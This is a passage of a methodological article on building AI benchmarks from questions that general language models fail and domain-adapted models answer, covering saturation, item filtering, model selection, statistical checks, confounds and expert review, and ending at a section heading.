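# Building benchmarks from questions that general AI models fail and domain models answer

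## What the method selects and why

A benchmark is a standardised test that uses a fixed set of questions or tasks and a marking rule to score AI models so that people can compare them. One way to build a benchmark is to start with far more questions than it needs and choose among them by looking at how existing models answer. The builder puts every question to general models, which are language models trained for broad use, and to domain models, which developers have adapted to one field, such as medicine or law, sometimes by attaching a search tool for that field's documents. The builder then keeps the questions that the general models mostly miss and the domain models mostly get right.

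An item is a question together with its answer key, the answer that counts as correct. The pool is all the candidate items before selection, and the mined set is the items that are selected. The selection models are the ones whose answers determine which items are selected. The evaluated models are the ones later scored on the mined set. The same model can be in both groups, which is one source of selection bias.

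### Why a benchmark stops separating models

Every benchmark score comes from a table with one row per item and one column per model. In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 if the model's answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. The average of a column is the model's score, and the average of a row is the share of models that got the item right, a crude measure of how easy the item is. Evaluators usually publish the column averages and discard the cells. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the cells too, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models on more than 160,000 items.

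A question that every model answers correctly adds one point to every total and leaves the gaps between models unchanged. As models improve, more questions fall into this group. Several leading models have passed 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come with no MMLU score. Scores are also high on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six recent models from three companies between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer set of tasks, five of those six models range from 21.4% to 64.6%.

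The usual word for this condition is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and are also close to the highest score that seems attainable. They measure the bunching with an index,

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference.

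The standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce, so S approaches 1 as the real gap shrinks below it. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

Bunching at the top is common, but the count of saturated benchmarks depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. By default, they treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Applied to the five best GPQA Diamond scores on OpenAI's page (96.0% down to 93.7%), their formula gives 0.93, which is "very high" saturation on their scale. Counting all 198 items in full gives 0.34, which is "moderate". In their own sensitivity check, switching from √n to n left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same band, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

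Very hard tests also become easy for newer models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as created and solved with "clockwork regularity".

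The standard response to saturation is to find harder questions, and selecting them with models takes little work. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, thinks this response is often mistaken. Hu re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks, most of them built from tasks that yield a quantity, such as a contest score or a speedup, and found that much of the saturation came from reducing each run to pass or fail. On one of them, ALE-Bench, the ten best agents have different contest scores but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. A higher threshold would only change where agents tie, so Hu recommends graded credit instead. This objection is good when the outcome is a quantity, but much weaker for an item with a single correct answer, where there may be no partial success to credit.

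### Four outcomes for one item

Give an item to one general model and one domain model, and one of four things happens.

| General model | Domain model | What the result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The item is easy for both, its wording gives the answer away, or both models met it in training. |
| Wrong | Right | The item needs something that adaptation to the field supplied. Or the general model slipped, the domain model guessed well or had seen the item before, or the key contains an error that the domain model shares. |
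| Right | Wrong | Adaptation cost the domain model some general ability, its search tool fetched a misleading document, or the general model guessed well. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The item is beyond both models, its wording is ambiguous, or its key is wrong. |

A hard-boundary question has the wrong–right pattern, meaning that the general selection models mostly fail it and the domain selection models mostly pass it. A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so one answer from each model is weak evidence. Builders can instead ask the question repeatedly and use the pass rate, which is the share of attempts the model gets right.

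In an invented example from toxicology, two general models and two domain models answer four items, one of each kind. Digoxin is a heart drug that is poisonous in overdose, and its antidote consists of antibody fragments that bind the drug in the blood.

| Item | Key | General A | General B | Domain C | Domain D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which organ does digoxin treat? | The heart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
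| A poisoned patient improves after the antidote, yet the total digoxin level in the blood has risen sharply. Does the rise alone call for more antidote? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A patient's body holds 3 mg of digoxin and each vial of antidote binds 0.5 mg. How many vials will bind all of it? | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What digoxin level should doctors aim for in heart failure? | 0.8–2.0 ng/mL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

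The question about the rising level is the hard-boundary one. Common laboratory tests count both free drug and drug already bound by the antidote, so a toxicologist expects a high total. A model that takes a higher level to mean worse poisoning gets the question wrong. The vial question is plain arithmetic, and only the domain models get it wrong. The heart-failure question has an outdated answer key. All four models gave the range that newer guidance recommends, roughly 0.5–0.9 ng/mL, and were marked wrong.

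Every model in the table scores 2 out of 4. If the benchmark keeps only the hard-boundary question, the same sixteen answers give the general models 0% and the domain models 100%. That gap reflects a real difference in what the models can do that the tied scores don't show, but it is not evidence that the domain models are better at toxicology overall.

### Hard, separating, representative

Benchmark builders filter questions to make a test hard, to distinguish between models, or to represent a field. Builders who achieve one of these goals can easily mistake that for achieving the others.

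A test is hard if models score low on it. The heart-failure item is as hard as an item can be because every model fails it, but deleting it would change no comparison between models. An item that every model answers correctly is equally useless for comparing them. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when a whole benchmark can't distinguish the top models even though they are not near its maximum score. They note that such a benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model arrives. Unsolved items can therefore be worth keeping in reserve, if their answer keys are correct.

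Difficulty also depends on who is taking the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated the difficulty of GPQA Diamond questions from the answers of 22 models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. People and models may find different things hard, or the labels may have been poor even for people. Either way, a builder who wants questions that models fail has reason to try them on models rather than rely on an expert's sense of what is tricky.

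A test separates models if better models reliably do better on it. For a single item, this is called discrimination, which has a statistical definition in test theory. In the OpenEval data, the stronger a model was overall, the more likely it was to answer one MMLU item correctly. Two other items showed no such pattern, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on them. Items like these are worth checking for ambiguity or a wrong answer key.

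Hard-boundary questions separate general selection models from domain selection models by construction, but that does not mean they also rank the models within either group. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) examined a similar case, question sets meant to be answerable by people but difficult for models. TrickMe separated humans from models but was weaker at distinguishing levels of skill, and Bamboogle favoured the models.

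A test represents a field if a score on it is a fair estimate of performance on the field's questions in general. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Inferring the second from the first is reasonable when the items resemble that universe, but a builder picks a mined set because its items are unusual. If 60 of 1,000 toxicology items are hard-boundary questions, a score on those 60 leaves performance on the other 940 unknown. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores, not of the test itself. A low score on a mined set may support the interpretation that a model fails questions medical models can answer, but it does not support the interpretation that the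 model knows little medicine.

### Where the idea comes from

Filtering test items by machine began as a way to remove shortcuts. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The language model RoBERTa got 72.0% of the pairs right, about twice what guessing would give, when it saw only the second sentence. Evidently, the wording of that sentence often revealed the answer.

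*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies AFLite, an algorithm that removes items that can be answered through a shortcut, without anyone having to identify the shortcut. AFLite represents each item as a list of numbers taken from a language model, then trains simple classifiers on many random portions of the data. Each classifier predicts the answers to the items it did not train on, and an item's predictability score is the share of those predictions that are correct. AFLite deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest until few predictable items are left or the set reaches a chosen minimum size. Sakaguchi and colleagues had introduced AFLite to build the WinoGrande benchmark, and Zellers and colleagues had introduced an earlier method, adversarial filtering, in 2018.

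On SNLI, the filter cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, whereas a random cut to the same size lowered it only to 88.3%. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may delete genuinely easy items along with those that are easy only because of a shortcut. It appears to have done so, since human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

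In *A Challenging Benchmark for Low-Resource Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) built Hard-Bench by training a weak classifier for a single pass through a dataset and keeping the examples that gave the largest errors or would have changed its weights the most. They used these examples mainly as small training sets and left the test sets ordinary, so most of their results concern learning from hard examples. On a task of judging whether a film review is positive, RoBERTa scored 91.5% after training on random examples and 50.6% after training on the hard ones. The ranking of the models also changed, but on that task all five language models scored between 45.6% and 51.4%, where guessing gives about 50%, so their ranking there is mostly noise. The selection also changed the mix of images. In a random sample of aeroplane pictures, 56% had a sky background, but in one of the hard selections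 none did.

Benchmarks built this way are often called "adversarial" because their builders keep the questions a model gets wrong. Nobody attacks the model or tampers with its input. The term also covers a different practice, in which people write new questions to make a model fail as it answers in real time. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of outside tests. That result is about training data, but it suggests that questions written to defeat a model differ systematically from ordinary ones.

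Hard subsets remain in use. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about legal and policy rules, builds its subsets by automatic filtering followed by human validation, because an average over thousands of items can obscure differences between models and takes a lot of compute. Scores on small subsets are less precise. GPT-4.1's best score on the numerical tax problems was 23.7%, with an uncertainty interval from 11.4% to 37.2%.

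AFLite and Hard-Bench are one-sided filters. They keep items that a model does badly on, without requiring any model to succeed. A model may fail an item because it is hard or because it is flawed, and Wang and colleagues added a human check to keep mislabelled examples out. A two-sided filter requires one group to fail and another, which can be people, to succeed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Yandex language model, describes medical and legal tests for which experts wrote questions around errors they found in the answers of several models, so as not to focus on the weaknesses of one. A second expert then answered each question without seeing the key. Hard-boundary selection uses domain models in place of the second expert. They can check a large pool of questions quickly but may have learned the same mistake that is in the key.

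## Choosing the general and domain models to compare

Hard-boundary selection assumes that the domain models have knowledge the general models lack. The filter finds questions even when this assumption is false, so a builder can easily miss the problem. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with UltraMedical, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained further on medical text. ("8B" is the model's size: 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) In one task, the models had to classify whether a term in a hospital record was jargon, meaning that a layperson would probably not understand it. The general model was right on 58.8% of 2,990 items and the medical model on 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The general model also did slightly better at picking a term's definition from five options, 76.1% to 74.1%, although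 the uncertainty intervals overlap.

Even so, there were 197 jargon items that only the medical model got right, and a builder could have mined them for a benchmark. The correct answer to 196 of them was "jargon". UltraMedical said "jargon" more often than the general model did, which also explains 367 of the 368 items that only the general model got right. A program that always answered "jargon" would score 99.5% on the mined set without any medical knowledge.

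### Testing the assumption before mining

The test needs a random sample of the pool, drawn before any filtering, and every candidate model has to answer it under the same conditions. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) is a good example to follow. Buskila gave 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to Gemma 3 4B, a small general model from Google, and to MedGemma 4B, its medical version. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

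| | MedGemma right | MedGemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma right** | 447 | 144 |
| **Gemma wrong** | 231 | 451 |

Only the 375 items that split the pair bear on which model knows more. If medical training had made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (|231 − 144| − 1)² / (231 + 144) = 19.7

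By chance alone, the value would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 19.7 less than one time in ten thousand. MedGemma therefore passes, with 53.3% to Gemma's 46.4%. At these rates, a random sample of about 500 items would detect the difference roughly four times in five, and a smaller difference would require a larger sample.

Passing doesn't guarantee that all 231 items are good. One model can get an item right and the other get it wrong for reasons unrelated to medicine. If this happens equally often in both directions, it could account for as many as 144 of the 231 items. This estimate is pessimistic, because some of the 144 items that only Gemma got right may test knowledge that MedGemma lost in its medical training.

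Buskila also ran both models with retrieval, which added passages from a medical collection to each question. Gemma got 156 questions right only with the passages and 145 right only without them, which is not a significant net gain (χ² = 0.33). A benchmark builder who treated Gemma with retrieval as the domain model would still have collected those 156 questions, 12% of the pool. Repeated attempts agreed at least 99% of the time, so random variation explains few of the 156.

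The builder should then sort the items in the domain-only group by correct answer, topic and format, which would have revealed UltraMedical's tendency immediately. It also helps to calculate how a fixed strategy would score on these items, such as always choosing "yes" or the longest option, and to have an expert read a few dozen of them to check whether they require knowledge of the field.

If a domain model fails the test, the builder can try a stronger one or train one from a more recent general model. The builder can also narrow the question pool to topics where the domain model does better. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write Chinese court judgments, reports that the legal model LegalOne-8B is competitive on criminal cases but often behind general models on civil and administrative ones. A builder could use criminal law questions alone, but should first repeat the test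 on a fresh sample of them, because the best of several topics will look good partly by luck. Human experts can also replace the domain model. If none of this works, the builder should switch to a method that needs no specialist group, such as item response theory.

### How domain models currently compare

Domain models often beat the general models they were built from but usually lose to the strongest general models available at the time. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares astronomy and general models on 204 text-only problems from the US astronomy Olympiad. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The general models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.708, 0.681 and 0.654. The best astronomy model, AstroSage 70B, averaged 0.333, about the same as GPT-OSS 20B, a general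 model less than a third of its size.

Results against general models of similar size are mixed. AstroSage 70B leads Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by 0.074, while AstroLLaMA 3 8B trails Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.037. AstroSage 8B leads Llama 3.1 8B by 0.083, but this version of Llama lacks the "Instruct" versions' training in following instructions and scored only 0.017. AstroSage 8B trails Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.020. Lama and colleagues don't judge domain adaptation by their results, because none of the astronomy models they tested is built on one of the strongest current general models.

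Medicine shows much the same pattern. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by mean win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, MedGemma scored higher than Gemma 3 at both 4B (0.378 versus 0.321) and 27B (0.502 versus 0.461), but the general model Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.663. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models gained about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, which has no medical tuning, had the best average. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models with 39.2%, while MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%.

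In law and finance, how a domain model compares with general models depends heavily on the age of its base model. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average of 0.448 on ChJGBench for DISC-LawLLM-7B, an older Chinese legal model, and 0.747 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The newer LegalOne-8B beat several general models with 65.1% on *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, though most other legal models trailed. LegalOne's developers left other legal models out of their comparisons in *LegalOne* (2026) because they considered them too far behind the leading general ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Dianjin-R1-7B, a financial model, beat its base but reached only 15.8%, against 40.0% for the general Qwen3-8B.

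The best recent evidence in favour of a specialised system comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, the clinical question-answering product OpenEvidence had a win rate 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

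Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had concluded the opposite in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. In the version that Nature Medicine later published, Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. One reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) accepted that frontier models score highly on standard benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design.

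Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's own platform, and the company ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed. The real clinical queries in the rival study came from an institution's ChatGPT service. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. Their study is also limited as a guide for mining benchmark items, because physicians said which answer they preferred, while an item needs a judgment of whether each answer was right.

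Companies tend to report more favourable figures for their own models. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) claims 66.0% for its tuned system on PRBench, a finance and law benchmark, against 48.7% for the general model it started from and 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Noeri adjusts the training data, the surrounding software and the model together, so even if its figures are right, not all of the gain comes from knowledge of finance and law. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) likewise claims that its Chinese legal model narrowly beat a much larger general model on LawBench, 60.95 to 59.74. Such claims are a good reason to include a model in the pre-mining test, but they can't replace the test.

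### What a gap shows under each design

These comparisons use different designs, and the same gap means different things under each.

| Comparison | What a gap suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | The further training helped | New answering habits, or extra training of any kind |
| Unmatched models of different sizes | One system is better on these items | Size, age, language, reasoning budget |
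| One model with and without retrieval | The documents helped | A longer or differently worded prompt |
| A model and human experts | The experts know things the model lacks | Time limits, experts' specialties, questions the model saw in training |

The models in a matched pair share a base, so they have the same size and architecture. A gap between them then comes from the further training, though not necessarily from facts about the field. Keng and Sun point out that UltraMedical differs from the general model in both data and training procedure, so their result can't isolate the effect of medical text. Further training also has side effects. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted 7B models to German medicine. The adapted models' win rate against a 24B general model rose about 3.5-fold, but they also mixed languages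 and gave wordier answers.

A stricter comparison gives the general model the same amount of extra training. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, continued training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5B to 14B, on either specialised text (legal, medical or accounting) or unfiltered web pages, with equal compute for each. The specialised models did better on Brazilian professional exams at every size. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave the correct option, which is more sensitive than accuracy but does not show how many items would change from wrong to right.

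When a matched pair uses small models, the general model may be too easy to beat. A model with Gemini's 97.4% accuracy would miss about 33 of Buskila's 1,273 questions, so it would correctly answer at least 198 of the 231 that only MedGemma answered correctly in the matched pair. Those 231 questions show what medical training added to a 4B model, but a current general model would miss few of them. A builder therefore needs matched pairs to show that domain training adds something, and strong unmatched general models to show that the gain isn't limited to questions they can already answer.

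Unmatched general and domain models differ in more than size. *LexRubric* attributes the legal models' poor performance to their smaller scale and earlier release and, for the SaulLM models, to training for legal systems other than China's. The performance gap between the general and legal models can't show how much each factor contributed.

A domain model that uses retrieval may outperform a general model because it knows more or only because it has better documents. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Model judges rated MedGemma significantly higher than Gemma when both worked from memory, but the difference was no longer significant once both had retrieved material. Builders can check for this by rerunning the general model with the domain model's documents. If it then answers correctly, the item tests access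 to a source, which may be worth testing but doesn't show that the domain model knows more.

Several other confounds can affect any of these designs:

- **Prompt format.** In *LAMUS* (2026), a study of classifying sentences in US court opinions, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered a general Qwen3 model's accuracy from 56.1% to 49.3%. Warner and colleagues found that small and medically tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so a strict marking program can record a correct answer as wrong.
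- **Refusals.** A general model may decline to discuss a lethal dose that it could state correctly. If the marking program counts the refusal as a wrong answer, the item looks like a gap in knowledge. Builders should record refusals separately and leave those items out of the comparison.
- **Reasoning budget.** This is how much text a model may produce while working towards an answer. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were modestly more accurate than plain language models but used more than ten times as much text. The general model should have a comparable budget before anyone credits the difference to medicine.
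- **Sampling settings.** Cisco's researchers gave reasoning models, including their own security model, a different randomness setting from other models, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. That may suit each model, but it adds one more difference between them.
- **The marker.** When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5 as the judge in the astronomy study, GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.328 to 0.488 and AstroSage 70B only from 0.333 to 0.363. A tie became a clear lead for the general model, with the same answers.

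### Human experts in the specialist's place

If no domain model passes the test, human specialists can take its place. In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 38,279 licensing exam questions on traditional Chinese medicine and tested 29 general models, none tuned for the subject. Three licensed practitioners from a panel of 101 each answered 4,801 of the questions, and their majority vote was right 64.9% of the time. Nine models, all from the Qwen family, did better, and the best, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, got 86.7%.

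Even against that model, the practitioners correctly answered about 400 questions (8.4%) that the model got wrong. These have the wrong–right pattern a builder is looking for, but about as many would be expected if the practitioners' errors and the model's errors were unrelated. Multiplying the practitioners' accuracy (64.9%) by the model's error rate (13.3%) gives an expected share of 8.6%. The model's misses are therefore not concentrated in questions that practitioners find easy. Each of the 400 may still be a good question, but together they don't identify a body of knowledge that practitioners have and the model lacks.

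The practitioners tended to find the same questions hard. All three missed the same 616 questions, more than twice as many as if their errors had been independent, yet Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 87.3% of those right. This may be because the model had seen many of the questions in training, since part of the collection came from an online archive of past papers. If it had memorised the answers, its accuracy would not depend much on how hard the questions are for people.

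Experts should take the same pre-mining test as models. Two financial experts averaged 84.8% on *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), but that included 100% on quantitative calculations and 32.3% on predicting share prices, where a correct answer from them would be weak evidence that an item is sound. Seniority also matters. On 100 random cases from *LiveClin* (2026), chief physicians were more accurate than attending physicians, and GPT-5 and o3 narrowly beat the attending physicians but not the chiefs. Working conditions may also have lowered the scores of the practitioners in TCMQA, who spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question. A builder who wants to know what specialists can answer should give them questions in their specialty and enough time to answer.

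### Several developers, and some models held back

One general model's failure may be a quirk of that model, and adding more models helps only if they differ. If three general models each have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they share a base and fail together, that figure stays close to the 20% for one model alone. In TCMQA, pairs of models agreed on which items they got right more than chance would predict, and up to ten times more than models agreed with practitioners. Gemma 4B and Gemma 27B should count as little more than one general model, and the two MedGemmas as little more than one medical model.

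The domain models need the same variety, because one model's answering habit can account for most of the mined set, as UltraMedical's would have. Matched pairs from several model families give a builder both variety and control. For example, a medical benchmark could use Gemma with MedGemma, a Llama model with a medical version of it, and a Qwen pair, together with the strongest general models from other developers. There is no set number, but with fewer than three independent models on each side, one unusual model has a lot of influence over which questions are selected.

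Some models must also be kept out of question selection. The selection models' scores on the mined set mostly reflect the selection rule, so only models not used for selection can show whether the performance difference extends to other general and domain models. Builders should reserve at least one of each, preferably from developers with no model in the selection group, since related models tend to share errors. They should also record the exact version of every model. This is not always possible with commercial products. Feng and colleagues, for example, could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by date.

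Some fields have too few good domain models to split between selecting questions and evaluation. If LegalOne-8B is the only legal model that can compete on a Chinese law pool, using it for selection leaves no comparable legal model to evaluate. The builder could instead use lawyers as the specialist group and keep LegalOne for evaluation, but the pool would be much smaller.

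## Finding questions that separate the two groups

A builder who has chosen the selection models can start mining. The procedure has six steps:

1. Assemble the pool.
2. Have each selection model answer every item several times.
3. Turn the answers into pass rates.
4. Apply a selection rule to the pass rates.
5. Balance the topics among the items that pass.
6. Send those items to experts.

Experts review the questions last because their review is the slowest and most expensive step. The models first cut the pool to a size that people can check properly.

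### Assembling the pool

The pool has to be far larger than the benchmark. Against a general model as accurate as Gemini, at most 2.6% of Buskila's medical exam items would qualify as hard-boundary questions. At that rate, finding 300 items takes a pool of about 11,600, and experts will reject some of those 300. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) reviewed 1,013 items by hand for *ARCH-B*, a benchmark about matching photographs of buildings to floor plans and other drawings, and kept 354. With equally strict reviewers, a final set of 300 would need a pool of about 33,000.

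Few fields have that many ready-made questions, so builders combine sources. *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of traditional Chinese medicine, includes 1,832 past licensing exam questions. A general model, Qwen3-32B, wrote further questions from structured records of herbs, symptoms and medicines, and almost 11,800 of these remained after licensed practitioners reviewed them. Exam questions come with official answer keys, but models may have seen them in training. Generated questions are new, and even the model that wrote one may fail it without the record.

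The builder then removes duplicates, which waste model runs and count the same fact more than once in the final score. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected questions in six areas to train models on. They found that measures of text similarity often flagged different questions that shared a template, so they deleted a question only if its whole text appeared inside another. Even this cautious rule removed 27.2% of their mathematics questions. The rule misses reworded duplicates, but a builder can look for those later among the much smaller number of questions that pass the filter.

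### Sampling answers

Each selection model answers each item k times, with some randomness switched on so that the attempts can differ.

The right number of attempts per item, k, depends on how consistently the models answer. Suppose the builder counts a pass rate of 0.25 or less as failing, and a general model would get an item right half the time. The model has a 31% chance of appearing to fail with four attempts, 14% with eight, and 4% with sixteen. Cheng and colleagues used sixteen. More consistent models, such as Buskila's, need fewer. A trial on about fifty items will show how consistent the models are.

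Testing 1,000 items on six models, with eight attempts per model, takes 48,000 answers. A preliminary round can eliminate the need for most of them. If each of three general models answers every item once, the builder can drop the items that at least two get right. If that removes 700 items, the whole job takes 17,400 answers. This will lose a few useful items, since one that each general model passes 20% of the time has about a 10% chance of being dropped. The builder should not reuse the preliminary answers in the pass rates, because the remaining items were kept partly because the models happened to get them wrong in that round.

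### The two-sided filter

For item i, let G(i) be the average pass rate of the general selection models and D(i) the average pass rate of the domain selection models. A two-sided filter can use two thresholds or a minimum gap:

- **Two thresholds:** keep item i if G(i) ≤ a and D(i) ≥ b.
- **Minimum gap:** keep item i if D(i) − G(i) ≥ c.

In the invented example below, two general models and two domain models answer six toxicology items ten times each. The thresholds are a = 0.25, b = 0.75 and c = 0.50. For comparison, the table includes a one-sided filter that uses only the general models.

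| Item | G | D | D − G | One-sided (G ≤ 0.25) | Two thresholds | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the usual antidote for a paracetamol overdose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| An adult with a certain snakebite needs six vials of antivenom. How many does a child need? | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Interpret a blood test taken late in methanol poisoning | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
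| Identify the poison in a rare mushroom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| State the blood lead level that calls for follow-up (outdated key) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Convert a dose from milligrams per kilogram to millilitres | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The antivenom question is a clear hard-boundary question. The answer is six, because the dose depends on the amount of venom, not the patient's size. A model that scales the dose to body weight, as doctors do with many drugs, gets it wrong.

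The one-sided filter also keeps the lead question, whose answer key no model matches, while both two-sided filters remove it. The minimum-gap filter is the looser of the two, since any item that meets these two thresholds has a gap of at least 0.50. It keeps the methanol question, which the general models answer correctly 40% of the time. That may be acceptable when the pool is small, but the same rule would keep an item with pass rates of 0.50 for general models and 1.00 for domain models, which the general models don't consistently fail.

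Averages can hide disagreement within a group. If one domain model always identifies the mushroom poison and the other never does, their average of 0.50 is too low and the builder drops the item. Using the best domain model's pass rate instead would keep the item, but would also give one model's habits or training data more influence on the mined set. Among general models, averaging can keep an item that one of them reliably answers. If one of the four always gets it right and the others never do, G is 0.25 and the item stays. A sensible default is to require every general model to score at or below a, but to require only a high average from the domain models.

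On a multiple-choice item with four options, a model that guesses at random on each attempt has a pass rate of about 0.25. If the builder sets a at 0.10, most of the items kept will be ones on which the general models do worse than guessing, usually because they repeatedly choose the same wrong option. Some of those options will reflect a real misconception, and others will be arguably correct. Adding options lowers the pass rate from guessing, and asking for a written answer reduces it to nearly zero.

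The builder should set the thresholds after the trial run and before mining the full pool. Otherwise, the builder may be tempted to adjust them until the gap between the groups looks impressive.

### Balancing topics and bringing in experts

Filtering changes the mix of topics as well as the difficulty. When Cheng and colleagues filtered their questions by pass rate, science fell from 15% of the set to 4%, and programming rose from 11% to 20%. Part of the change came from a stricter rule for science, but even a uniform rule will remove more questions from some topics than others. If a medical benchmark loses most of its paediatrics questions this way, its total score is a poor measure of performance in paediatrics.

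The simplest remedy is to select the hardest questions within each topic. Hua and colleagues took the 400 hardest items from each of their 13 tasks. Zhang, Han and colleagues built a benchmark from images and video of operations in *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), and ranked the samples within each of 11 source datasets to choose a hard subset. A fixed quota can't select for difficulty when a dataset is no larger than the quota. One of the 11 datasets, which covers a safety check in gallbladder surgery, had only 96 samples, and all of them are in the hard subset regardless of difficulty.

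When a filter keeps only questions that general models fail and domain models answer, a maximum for each topic is safer than a fixed quota. A maximum stops topics with many suitable questions from crowding out the rest, and it leaves shortages visible, so the builder can look for more questions or report the gap. Lowering the filter's threshold for a topic that falls short would add questions that don't separate the two groups. The target mix of topics should come from outside the question pool, for example from an exam syllabus or from how often each topic comes up in practice.

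Experts then check whether each remaining question is clear and its listed answer is correct. Two reviewers checked every ARCH-B question. They could see how many models had answered it correctly, but not which models had done so or what answer any model had chosen, so a model's answer could not sway them. They could also answer the question themselves before judging it.

Experts often improve an item's wording during review, but its pass rates were measured on the old wording. Clearing up an ambiguity may turn an item that general models failed into one they answer easily. Any item that changes in review should go back to the selection models.

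### Published rules that only require failure

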